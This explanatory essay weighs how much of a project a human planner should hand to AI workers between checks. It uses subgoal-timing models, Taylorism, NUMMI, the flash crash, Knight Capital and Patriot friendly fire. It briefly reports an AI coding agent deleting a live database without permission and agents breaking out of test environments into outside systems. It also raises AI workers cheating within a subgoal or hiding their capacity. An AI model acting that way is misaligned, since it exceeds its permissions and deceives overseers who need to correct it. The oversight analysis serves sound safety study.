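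A more practical problem for the formula is that a worker that fails a subgoal is likely to fail again if the planner simply tells it to try again. Ruiqi Zhao cites an observation by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, when independent attempts would have produced about 60%. After a failure, the planner may therefore have to rewrite the instruction or divide the subgoal, which takes more of her time than the formula allows. This probably favours somewhat smaller subgoals, since they make it easier to see which part of the project is causing trouble.

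### Checking more often where the risk is higher

Subgoals can differ in size. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled a task in which each step has its own chance of success. If a check reveals an error, the person looks through the steps since the previous check to find and correct the first wrong one, and the agent redoes the work from there. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the expected total time. In an example with five steps whose chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, it places checks after the second and third steps, and the last two steps run together.

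Zhou and colleagues tested this with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents with planted errors in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. People took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks than with checks only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. This is evidence about reviewing, because the participants did not choose the agents' steps. In an earlier trial with eight people and real agents, participants failed to find an existing error in 5 of 40 tasks. Three of those cases were in the cooking game, where people saw that the result was wrong but could not find where the error began.

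A planner can also adjust the size of subgoals to how the work is going. *Cadence*, a 2026 study of coding agents, used an AI monitor that read each agent's recent work at fixed intervals and gave it advice. Among runs that were in trouble, the share of problems solved fell from 23.87% with a check every 3 steps to 14.19% with a check every 15. Among healthy runs, it stayed above 88% at every interval. The monitor was not a person, but the result suggests that a planner should shorten subgoals when a worker starts to struggle and lengthen them when the work is going well.

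### Missed errors and actions that cannot be undone

In the basic formula, a failure costs only time because the planner always catches it. Zhao and colleagues also work out what happens when checks are imperfect. If a share f of results are wrong, and the checker misses a share m of those but never rejects good work, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

fm / (1 − f + fm)

Suppose the planner misses one bad result in five. If she divides the booking system into 20 two-hour subgoals, she has about a 38% chance of accepting at least one bad result. With eight five-hour subgoals, the chance is about 40%. Size by itself hardly matters here, because larger subgoals fail more often but there are fewer of them. But faults are harder to spot in a larger piece of work. If she misses two bad results in five when the subgoals take five hours, the chance of accepting at least one rises to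 63%.

A firm that cares about errors may choose subgoal sizes to meet a reliability target instead of finishing as fast as possible. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a formula for this. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps between checks should be at most

ln τ / ln p

where τ is the lowest acceptable chance that the whole stretch is correct. With p at 95% and τ at 50%, the limit is 13 steps.

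For the worker with a 12-hour horizon, a 90% target limits subgoals to 1.8 hours under the half-life model and reduces the speed-up from 5.0 to 3.8. A 99% target limits them to about 10 minutes, which makes the pair slower than a lone developer. At these targets, the shape of the failure curve matters a great deal. With Hamilton's k of 0.6, the 90% target allows only about half an hour, and the speed-up is about 1.5. Nobody can yet say with confidence how small a subgoal must be to be highly reliable. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time.

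Even when every stretch meets its target, the upper bound on the risk for the whole project rises as the project gets longer. Li and colleagues calculate that, over 100 steps with a check every 13, the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place could be as high as 3.8%, assuming each check corrects 99% of the errors that reach it.

Some failures also cannot be fixed by redoing the work. Li and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database without permission while code changes were forbidden. No choice of L protects against this if the deletion happens before the next handoff. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends checks before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, since a check after a payment or a sent message comes too late. In the booking system, a subgoal should therefore end before the worker deletes duplicate patient records or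 emails the clinics' customers, even if the worker has done only ten minutes of work.

### What larger subgoals do to oversight

Moving from 20 subgoals to eight gives the planner less than half as many chances to change direction. The worker makes more decisions itself, and each report condenses more steps, a problem that *When Agents Act Unwatched* calls compression. Larger subgoals also weaken the safety case for short-horizon training, because that training doesn't prevent cheating within a single subgoal, and a system has more opportunity to cheat in a five-hour subgoal than in a two-hour one.

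Very small subgoals can weaken oversight too. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less carefully when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. A planner who has 160 handoffs, each covering 15 minutes of work, may start to approve results without reading them. She would have more formal control than with 20 handoffs but might catch fewer mistakes.

### When it is rational to delegate

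How much a planner should hand over also depends on how far she trusts the worker's judgement and aims. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when a person should let an AI system decide for her. Their answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its "reach", meaning the actions available to it and the problems it therefore encounters. Earlier economic models of delegation assumed that the person knows how biased her agent is, whereas this one allows her to be unsure.

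A person must meet severe conditions before delegating every possible decision to an AI system. Even when the system shares her values, she must trust it totally, which means that whenever she learns it expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that much herself. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if its values may differ from hers, she must also agree with its preferences between actions once she knows its beliefs and values.

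Delegating a limited kind of decision requires much less. Suppose she will be offered a bet on rain and thinks the chance is 50%. She knows the system will estimate either 60% or 40%, but she believes it is too cautious, and that rain is certain when it reports 60% and impossible when it reports 40%. Even when rain is certain, the system wouldn't pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, but she wouldn't either if she relied on her own estimate. At every price, she expects the system to do at least as well as she would alone, so she should let it decide even though she disagrees with its estimates.

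A person may find it worth delegating to a capable system whose values differ slightly from hers, because it has better options than she does. But its abilities may also lead it into risky situations that she would never have faced. She therefore has to compare the problems each of them would face, as well as how well each would decide.

This theory assumes ideally rational agents and ignores handoff time, so it cannot give a best size in hours. But it suggests that hours are an incomplete measure of how much a planner delegates. A ten-minute subgoal with access to the live records and permission to email every patient requires much more trust than a five-hour subgoal to rewrite the import program on a test copy of the database. The longer subgoal leaves the worker many decisions, but few that could harm the clinics.

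## Taylor's separation of planning from execution in factories

Frederick Taylor, an engineer who started as a day labourer in an American machine shop in 1878, tried a similar arrangement with human workers. Managers planned each job in detail, and workers carried it out. His system and its successors left a long record of what separate planners cost a firm. But some of those costs arose because people dislike taking orders all day, and these may not apply to AI workers.

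### How Taylor's system worked

In most factories of the early 1900s, workers decided for themselves how to do a job. Taylor (1911) claimed in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that in nineteen workplaces out of twenty, workers believed that working hard was against their interests, so they worked slowly and pretended to work fast. He also thought that even a willing worker could not plan well, because nobody can be at a machine and a desk at the same time.

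Under Taylor's system, a planning department planned each worker's job at least a day ahead. It gave him a card with written instructions on what to do, how to do it and exactly how long it should take. If he did the job correctly and on time, he earned 30% to 100% more than ordinary wages. Several specialists wrote each card. One chose the cutting speeds and tools, another worked out the best motions for setting up the work, and a third made the timetable. Taylor expected many workers to ignore the cards, so he replaced the single foreman with eight "functional foremen", each in charge of one thing, such as machine speed, repairs or the order of jobs.

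Taylor's planners therefore chose the method as well as the subgoal. The planner of the booking system asks the worker to get the old records into the new database, and the worker decides how. A planner in Taylor's style would also write out the steps of the import.

To find the best method for a job, Taylor's staff watched 10 or 15 skilled people, preferably at different firms, and timed each small movement with a stopwatch. They dropped the useless movements and combined the quickest ones into a standard method that everyone had to follow. Workers could suggest improvements, and managers would test each one and adopt it for the whole factory if it worked.

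Taylor's best argument for separate planners was metal cutting. He and his colleagues spent 26 years studying how fast a machine should cut and recorded at least 30,000 experiments. The answer depended on twelve variables. A good mathematician needed two to six hours to calculate it for a single job, which was usually longer than the job itself. They eventually made a slide rule that gave the answer in under half a minute. A machinist could not have discovered all this from his own experience, so the planners had important knowledge that he lacked.

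### The pig-iron story

Taylor's most famous example involved much simpler work. The Bethlehem Steel Company wanted to load 80,000 tons of pig iron, crude iron in blocks of about 92 pounds, onto railway cars. According to Taylor, its gang of about 75 men loaded an average of 12½ long tons each per day, but he calculated that a first-class man could load 47 or 48. He chose a man he called Schmidt, and a supervisor with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, walk and rest. Schmidt loaded 47½ tons on his first day, and his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day. On these figures, his labour cost per ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9, excluding the supervisor's wages. Taylor wrote that Schmidt kept up this pace for three years and that other men learned to match it.

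In a 1974 article, Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni checked the story using the original report on the loading work, which James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle wrote for the company in June 1899. They concluded that the story is mainly fiction, according to American Heritage's *Vell, Den, I Vas A High-priced Man* (2026). In *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, Wrege and Hodgetts (2000) went back to the primary sources and also found the story wrong.

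Schmidt was a real person, whom ExplorePAHistory, a Pennsylvania history website, identifies as Henry Noll. The site adds that Bethlehem fired Taylor in 1901 for causing "continual strife". But *Frederick W. Taylor's 'Pig Iron Observations' at Bethlehem* (Greenwood and Wrege, 1998) dates the observations from 10 March to 31 May 1899, a much shorter period than Taylor's three years. A *Letter to the Editor* of a management-history journal says Taylor's associate Morris Cooke took the story from Taylor's talks and embellished it.

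Even if every figure were correct, nobody could tell how much the planning contributed, because Taylor picked an unusually strong man and raised his pay by 60% at the same time as he gave him instructions.

### What planners do not know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known account of why separate planners make mistakes, although he was writing about whole economies rather than factories. He accepted that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But good decisions also depend on local facts, such as which machine is idle or which warehouse has spare stock. These facts change constantly, and the people on the spot learn them first.

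Statistics do not solve this problem, because whoever compiles them has to treat different things as if they were the same. The worker does this too when it reports in the booking system that "the import succeeded," treating a clinic with 15-minute appointments like all the others.

Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on local facts should go to the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know how his decision fits with everyone else's, and prices provide much of this information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to know why. The planner of the booking system could do something similar by telling her workers how much the clinics care about accuracy compared with speed. The workers could then settle small conflicts between the two without asking her.

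Hayek's argument is weaker for a small project than for an economy, because a factory planner can walk over to a machine and ask about it. But that takes time, and she has to know there is something to ask about.

Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, describes what happened when planners didn't consult workers. He interviewed workers, managers and union officials, many of whom had worked at General Motors' car plant in Fremont, California. Ted Holman, a team leader, told him that industrial engineers, the staff who designed jobs and set times for them, missed details such as the height of the parts or the position of the hoses. Joel Smith, a union representative, said that the foreman would usually nod at an engineer's design and then change it. The worker would nod at the foreman, do the job his own way and pretend to follow instructions when the boss walked past. The company could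 not improve its official methods, because they did not describe how the work was being done.

### Lost skills, hidden knowledge and slow changes

Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), argued that Taylor's separation of planning from execution took skill and control away from workers. Managers gathered what experienced workers knew, turned it into rules and gave each worker a small piece of the job. Workers who no longer planned lost the chance to learn how, and employers could replace them more easily. Taylor had answered this kind of criticism by comparing his workers to surgeons, who learn under close supervision before using their own judgement, and by saying that labourers trained under his system moved up to machine work. Both can happen in the same factory, since a machinist who joins the planning department gains skills that the people still at the machines no longer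 practise.

Workers also had a reason to hide what they knew. If a worker showed that he could do a 60-minute job in 45 minutes, his managers might give him more to do. Bill Borton, who managed the metal-pressing department at the successor to the Fremont plant, told Adler that under the old system workers beat the engineers by slowing down to make a job look harder. The planners then based their times on work done more slowly than necessary.

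Separating planning from execution also made factories slow to adapt. Borton estimated that a traditional car plant needed six months to a year to adjust to a new assembly line speed. Engineers had to spend thousands of hours dividing up the work again, using data that had little to do with how the line really ran. Workers suspected a trick whenever managers changed anything. When sales fell, it was easier to lay off a whole shift than to slow the line.

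### The Fremont plant before and after NUMMI

General Motors closed the Fremont plant in 1982. Two years later, GM and Toyota reopened it as a joint venture called New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI. About 85% of the workers NUMMI hired had worked at the plant before, and the same union represented them.

| | General Motors Fremont | NUMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per car | 43.1 (1978) | 20.8 (1986) |
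| Absenteeism | 20–25% | about 3% |
| Formal complaints by workers | over 700 unresolved at closure | about 30 filed in four years |
| Industrial engineers setting work methods | 82 | none |
| Busy time per minute for an experienced worker | 45 seconds | about 57 seconds |

NUMMI specified work even more precisely than General Motors had, but the workers wrote the standards. Team members learned to analyse jobs and timed one another with stopwatches. They broke the best performance into small steps, looked for improvements, and compared their version with the other shift's. Everyone then had to follow the agreed method to the second until the team changed it. According to Borton, NUMMI could adjust to a new line speed in four to six weeks. He also told Adler that output on his best line for pressing parts rose from 240 pieces an hour to almost 400 in two years, and that over 90% of the increase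 came from training and workers' suggestions.

Workers could also report problems immediately by pulling a cord. A team leader then came over, and the line stopped only if he could not deal with the problem before the next car arrived. Workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day, and the line stood still for about 30 minutes, or 6%, of each eight-hour shift. Bob Silva, a team leader and union critic, complained that supervisors sometimes restarted the line without asking what was wrong. Later interviews suggested to Adler that the problem was temporary.

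The fall in hours per car exaggerates the effect of better management, because the two plants made different cars with different equipment. John Krafcik, who compiled the figures, also compared NUMMI with a General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. NUMMI needed 49% fewer hours per car, but only 36% fewer after he adjusted for differences such as car size and the amount of automated welding.

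NUMMI's workers were also busy for 57 seconds of each minute, compared with 45 at GM's Fremont plant. That change would by itself reduce the hours per car by 21%. If Framingham's workers kept the same pace as Fremont's, it could explain roughly half of the adjusted difference between Framingham and NUMMI.

Other changes may have helped. NUMMI promised to avoid layoffs, and Toyota designed its cars to be easy to build. Many workers were afraid of losing their jobs again, since 40% of those laid off from Fremont were still unemployed at the end of 1983. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, thought fear alone didn't explain the results. He said many other plants had closed and laid people off but had not seen similar improvements, because their managers went on as before.

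The new system did not remove the old reason for hiding knowledge. Carlos Romero, an assembly worker, said he would not tell managers if he had a few seconds to spare, because they would give him more work. In 1993, the federal workplace-safety agency cited the plant for paying too little attention to physical strain when it introduced a new model, according to *Ergonomics, Employee Involvement, and the Toyota Production System*, a study of the incident. A critic in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*, a debate comparing NUMMI with Volvo's Uddevalla plant, called NUMMI's approach "revamped and intensified Taylorism".

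NUMMI is evidence about who should choose the method. Managers still set the teams' goals by deciding which cars to build, how many to make and how fast the line should run. Teams also had to agree their methods with the teams before and after them on the line. For the booking system, this supports letting the AI worker decide how to import the records, but NUMMI never tried letting workers decide what to do next.

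### Evidence from steel plants

A single factory can't show which of its many changes mattered. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, compared 36 production lines at 17 companies, all doing the same kind of finishing work on steel. Some lines had narrow jobs, strict rules and close supervision. Others combined teams, flexible jobs and training with incentive pay and job security, and these lines were substantially more productive. A companion paper, Ichniowski (1995), describes up to 2,190 monthly records from the lines, about five years of data for each.

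Ichniowski and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study that adopting just one of the newer practices had no effect on productivity. This makes sense if the practices depend on one another. A worker with a flexible job but no training may not know what to do with the freedom, and one without job security may keep an improvement to himself. Yet in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Systems on Economic Performance*, a study of 41 American and Japanese lines, Ichniowski and Shaw (1999) found that most of the American plants had only one or two features of the full system used in Japan.

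The firms chose their own practices, so well-run firms may have been more likely to adopt the new ones. The study also compares whole systems of work, and planning was only one part of each. Still, it suggests that a firm that gives an AI worker more freedom should also give it the information to use that freedom well.

### Sending only the exceptions to a manager

Taylor's list of methods includes the "exception principle", under which managers deal only with cases that depart from the standard. The economist Luis Garicano built a model of firms around a similar idea in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers handle routine problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to a manager who knows more.

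In a simple version of this model, each worker meets one problem an hour and can solve a share z of them. Each problem that reaches the manager takes h hours of her time. The number of workers she can support is

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

If workers solve 80% of their problems and each remaining one takes the manager 15 minutes, she can support 20 workers. If they solve 90%, she can support 40. But if every piece of work goes to her, as in the booking system, she can support only four.

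Training every worker to handle every problem would be wasteful, because each worker would rarely use the most advanced knowledge. One expert manager can use it on behalf of many workers. In Garicano's model, firms therefore pass more problems upwards when communication becomes easier, and train workers to solve more themselves when knowledge becomes easier to acquire. Knowledge is very easy to spread among AI workers, since a firm can run many copies of the same model. On productivity grounds alone, this is a reason to let AI workers make more decisions.

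The model assumes that workers know when they are stuck. This is a serious weakness if AI workers make mistakes without noticing, because the manager never hears about them. Garicano's manager also plans less than the planner of the booking system, since she answers questions when they arise but does not choose the next task after every success.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this kind of model. Firms can turn computing power into AI agents that either work by themselves or only advise people. Total output is higher when the agents can work by themselves. The most knowledgeable people gain most from agents that can do so, and the least knowledgeable gain most from agents that only advise.

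In models of this kind, anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. A human manager is therefore useful only if she knows more than the AI worker. Suppose the worker can solve 90 problems out of 100 and she can solve 60. Her 60 are all among its 90, so she can't help with any of the 10 it passes to her. A rule that keeps her in charge would then use her time without solving any more problems.

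*The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and allows people and machines to have different strengths. The person in the example might then solve 4 of the 10 problems that the AI worker can't, even though she would do worse overall. Often nobody can tell beforehand who can best solve a problem, and letting the worker try first is one way to find out. So people could remain useful as managers long after AI systems overtake them on most tasks. But these models measure only output and leave out any safety that human control might provide.

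### Which costs would remain with AI workers

Many of the costs of Taylor's system came from human boredom and resentment. Workers stayed at home, filed complaints, and sometimes went on strike when managers introduced the system too quickly. Taylor thought he had to pay large bonuses to get people to follow instructions. A firm using AI workers would avoid these costs. But AI workers also don't save their strength for the evening, so the firm could not expect the part of NUMMI's improvement that came from people working more of each minute.

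Whether AI workers would hide what they know depends on how developers train them. The Fremont worker slowed down today to avoid extra work tomorrow. A system trained by the method of Farquhar and colleagues gains nothing from doing this, but one trained on long tasks might, if a heavier workload or closer attention would frustrate its aims. Short-horizon training might therefore save a planner some of the trouble Taylor's managers had in finding out how fast people could work, though it wouldn't stop a worker from hiding faults in its current step.

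Braverman's loss of skill also works differently for a model, which does not forget how to plan when it is given small tasks, because its trained parameters stay the same while it works. The person in charge is more likely to end up without the knowledge she needs, whether or not using AI erodes her skills. If she never looks at the code, she may write instructions for work she does not understand, as the engineers at Fremont did.

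Local knowledge would still be lost even if the worker were willing to share everything, because the planner would have to read it. NUMMI's approach would help, because a worker that chooses its own method can use what it learns without first explaining it to the planner. The professionals whom Petridis and colleagues studied gave up this advantage when they spelled out each step for an AI system.

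Planners' slow reactions could be a bigger problem with AI workers than they were in Taylor's factories. Taylor planned a day ahead for human workers. An AI worker ten times as fast as a person would do 80 hours of skilled human work in an eight-hour day, enough to build two booking systems. If it learns something important in the first few minutes, a plan written the day before may send it in the wrong direction for the rest of the day.

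A version of NUMMI's cord could be part of the answer. When the worker finds the clinic with 15-minute appointments, it could send the planner a question and carry on importing the other clinics' records while she decides. She would still spend time on the question, but the project would not have to wait for her. This only works when the worker has something else to do that doesn't depend on her answer. If appointment length affects the design of the whole database, the worker has to stop.

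## Trading, air defence and cyber defence, where machines outpace human planning

A NUMMI worker who pulled the cord could get help before the next car arrived. In some fields, a machine can do serious damage before anyone can intervene, so people have to do most of their planning beforehand. Stock trading and air defence have worked this way for decades, and official investigations describe what happened when the plans were wrong.

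### Supervisory control

In the 1960s, the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied how a person on Earth could control a robot arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes more than two seconds to make the round trip, so an operator who steered the arm directly would have to make a small movement, wait to see the result and then make another. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed that the operator instead send a goal and some limits to a computer on the arm, which would work out the movements. This is called *supervisory control*. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the results.

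The planner of the booking system also supervises, but her worker stops after every subgoal. A trading program or a missile battery in automatic mode keeps going until it reaches a limit or a person intervenes. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist, describes this difference in *Patriot Wars*, his account of more than 35 years with the Patriot air-defence system. An operator "in the loop" has to authorise each action, while one "on the loop" watches and can step in. The cases below mostly concern people on the loop, who set bounds in advance and then monitored a machine, rather than choosing its subgoals one at a time or reviewing finished work.

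Setting the bounds can be very quick. In 2010, the chairman of the American futures regulator, the CFTC, described how an investor places a large order. She picks a trading program from a menu and sets a time period, the largest share of the market's volume that her trades may make up, and how much of the order others can see. Then she clicks "OK", and the program starts trading.

### The flash crash of May 2010

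On 6 May 2010, when American share prices were already falling, a mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the official summary quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the company started a program at 2:32 p.m. that was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume.

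This limit would normally be cautious, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing many of the same contracts back and forth. Every trade counted as volume, so the program sold faster even though few investors wanted to buy and hold the contracts. Its own sales also led to more trading, which raised the volume further.

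By 2:42 p.m., the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down 3.9% for the day. It then fell another 5.5% in five minutes, the chairman of the SEC, the stock-market regulator, testified. Duffy (2010), who headed the company that runs the E-Mini market, testified that the E-Mini's sharpest drop took about half a second. A person needs nearly half that time to react to a light. The exchange's computers followed a rule for such drops and paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

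The fund company's staff had 13 minutes before that pause to stop their program, so reaction time alone doesn't explain why it kept selling. Perhaps they saw the price falling on a bad day and didn't suspect a fault in the order. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and continued until 2:51, after prices had started to recover. If it completed the order, it sold more than half of the contracts after the pause.

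Waddell & Reed, widely reported to be the seller, denied that its trades had been disruptive. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm pointed out that they made up only about 1% of the day's volume. But the day's volume is a poor comparison for 13 minutes of selling, during which long-term sellers as a group sold about 80,000 contracts net and the program accounted for about 35,000 of them.

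### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight neither admitted nor denied them. A technician had failed to copy new software onto one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it, and a change in 2005 had disabled the part that detected when an order was complete. When customers' orders reached the server without the new software, Power Peg started up and kept trading.

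Knight's trading software turned 212 orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

Knight's managers had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, and enforcing it could have prevented most of this. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second. But nobody had connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy.

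Knight's staff had also missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, the firm's computers sent them 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them.

Forty-five minutes was long enough for a person to disconnect the system, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and its technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. At one point, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, waiting 15 minutes for a decision, the length of one handoff in the booking system, would have cost about $150 million.

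### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The American army used Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

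Other people had made most of that decision for the crew. Programmers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, so a descending plane could match them. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado's device for identifying itself as friendly had failed, probably because it lost power. The crew might still have recognised the plane if they had known more about the surrounding air traffic, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Ministry of Defence thought the computer would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

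Commanders then tried to add a human check. Hawley reports that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Soon afterwards, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on an American F-18 and killed its pilot.

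These crews were poorly placed to correct the system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports a briefing in which the army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had faded. A general described the difficulty of staying alert as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring, and that a highly automated system with a badly trained crew is effectively fully automatic.

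Automation also did much of what the army wanted. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and a probable ninth. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and procedures designed for heavy missile attacks were poorly suited to such crowded friendly airspace. The board recommended giving operators more control. An Army Research Laboratory team had already given the same advice, which *Not by widgets alone* reports in Armed Forces Journal.

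After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force went further and banned Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the ban "took Patriot out of the fight". No more missiles came, so the ban did no harm. If Iraq had fired another, many people could have died because a unit had to wait for permission.

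### How fast cyber attacks leave defenders to act

Cyber defence can allow people more time than this, though that time is shrinking. In a 2025 assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the time between a software flaw being announced and attackers using it had fallen to days. It expected AI to shorten this further.

Repairs are getting faster too. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems found and fixed software flaws without human help. They took about 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. An engineer has plenty of time to check such a repair before installing it if attackers need three days to exploit the flaw, but if they need only an hour, she has 15 minutes and must already be awake.

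Once an attacker is inside a network, a firm can still gain time by authorising a reversible response in advance. For example, a program could disconnect any laptop that suddenly starts copying thousands of files, and an analyst could decide in the morning whether it was an attack. If it was a false alarm, an employee loses an evening's work, whereas nobody can undo a hit on a friendly plane. People can therefore safely give a fast machine more freedom when its mistakes are easy to reverse.

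### What an hour of waiting costs

The time formula for the booking system measures delay in hours, not money. If the clinics plan to start online booking next month, five hours of handoffs may cost them little more than the planner's wages. Knight lost more in a minute than the whole booking system would cost to build. Human planning costs more when an opponent or a market keeps moving than when the situation will stay much the same until the planner answers.

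Even in fast fields, many decisions can wait. Knight's managers had months to connect their position limit to an automatic stop, and the army had years to adjust Patriot's criteria. People can therefore set goals and limits in advance without losing much speed, but they may set them for conditions that no longer hold. Patriot's automatic mode, for example, came from Safeguard, a system built to fight a nuclear war at the edge of space, where no friendly planes would be flying.

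### Pressure to take people out

Delay can also let competitors get ahead. In a 2023 talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that AI systems would eventually outperform people at basically every job. Companies run by AI systems could then make decisions much faster than those run by people, so there would be a strong incentive to hand over control. He thought the same might happen in armies and governments.

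Schulman proposed that AI systems ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person approving it would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, and the system might teach her the background and even quiz her. She would then approve plans rather than write them. This would take much longer than clicking "OK", and Schulman expected heavy pressure to drop the requirement for that reason.

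In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen expects AIs that act by themselves (*agent AIs*) to outcompete those that only give people information or advice (*tool AIs*). One reason is that agents don't have to wait for a person, who may be too slow to be useful in a business like high-frequency trading. He also expects agents to become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own experiments, data and calculations can learn more from the same effort.

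A short-horizon worker falls between Gwern's two types. While it imports the clinics' records, it can decide which files to open and which tests to run, so it keeps some of an agent's advantages. It loses them at the handoff because it has to wait and cannot choose what to investigate next.

How much a competitor gains from speed depends on the market. The clinics might not care that human planning makes their booking system take 9 hours instead of 4.25. But if two trading firms spot the same mispriced share, the faster one may take the whole profit, even if it is only a second ahead.

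### Can most decisions wait?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks fears of this competition are exaggerated. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he responds to a 2024 paper in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, warned that organisations might have to cut back on human checks or be outcompeted. Lee points out that banks and hospitals could already work faster with less oversight, but they keep it because a serious mistake would do them more harm than the delay.

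His main example is a factory. Even if an AI system can draw up a perfect blueprint in five minutes, building the factory still takes months or years. If construction takes a year, a week of human review adds only about 2% to the schedule. The review may also improve the design, since a chief executive who sees the blueprint might remember a requirement she forgot to mention.

Lee does not argue for approving every small step. When he tried the coding agent Claude Code, he often did not understand the actions it needed permission for, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He prefers to let agents work freely in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment with only the files they need, and to check their work before using it. This would avoid many handoffs, but it depends on the agents staying inside the sandbox. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into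 outside organisations' systems during tests.

A reader objected that the factory example is misleading because speed matters so little there, whereas nobody would want a bodyguard who had to wait for approval while an enemy's AI system attacked. Lee agreed in Understanding AI's comment section that combat is one of the harder cases. He expects armies to let a drone decide when to fire at its assigned target, while generals still decide where on the battlefield to send it and what kinds of target it may attack.

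This resembles Drexler's division between tactics and strategy, and it is convincing as long as strategic decisions remain slow. But if one side can redirect all its drones every minute, the other side's generals may have to choose a part of the battlefield just as often. The factory example also doesn't apply to work done entirely on computers. The booking system requires no physical construction, so once the worker is fast enough, handoffs take up most of the project's time.

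### Rules that bind every competitor

If a rule slows every trader equally, no one gains speed by leaving people out of the decision. The five-second pause in the E-Mini market did this on a small scale, since nobody could trade there until it ended. But it did not cover the markets for individual shares, where a second crisis began at about the same time. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) counted more than 20,000 trades that afternoon at prices more than 60% away from their levels moments earlier. Within weeks, exchanges proposed market-wide five-minute pauses for individual shares in the S&P 500, as the chairman of the SEC told Congress. A five-second pause mainly gives buyers time to return, but five minutes is long enough for people to look for the cause.

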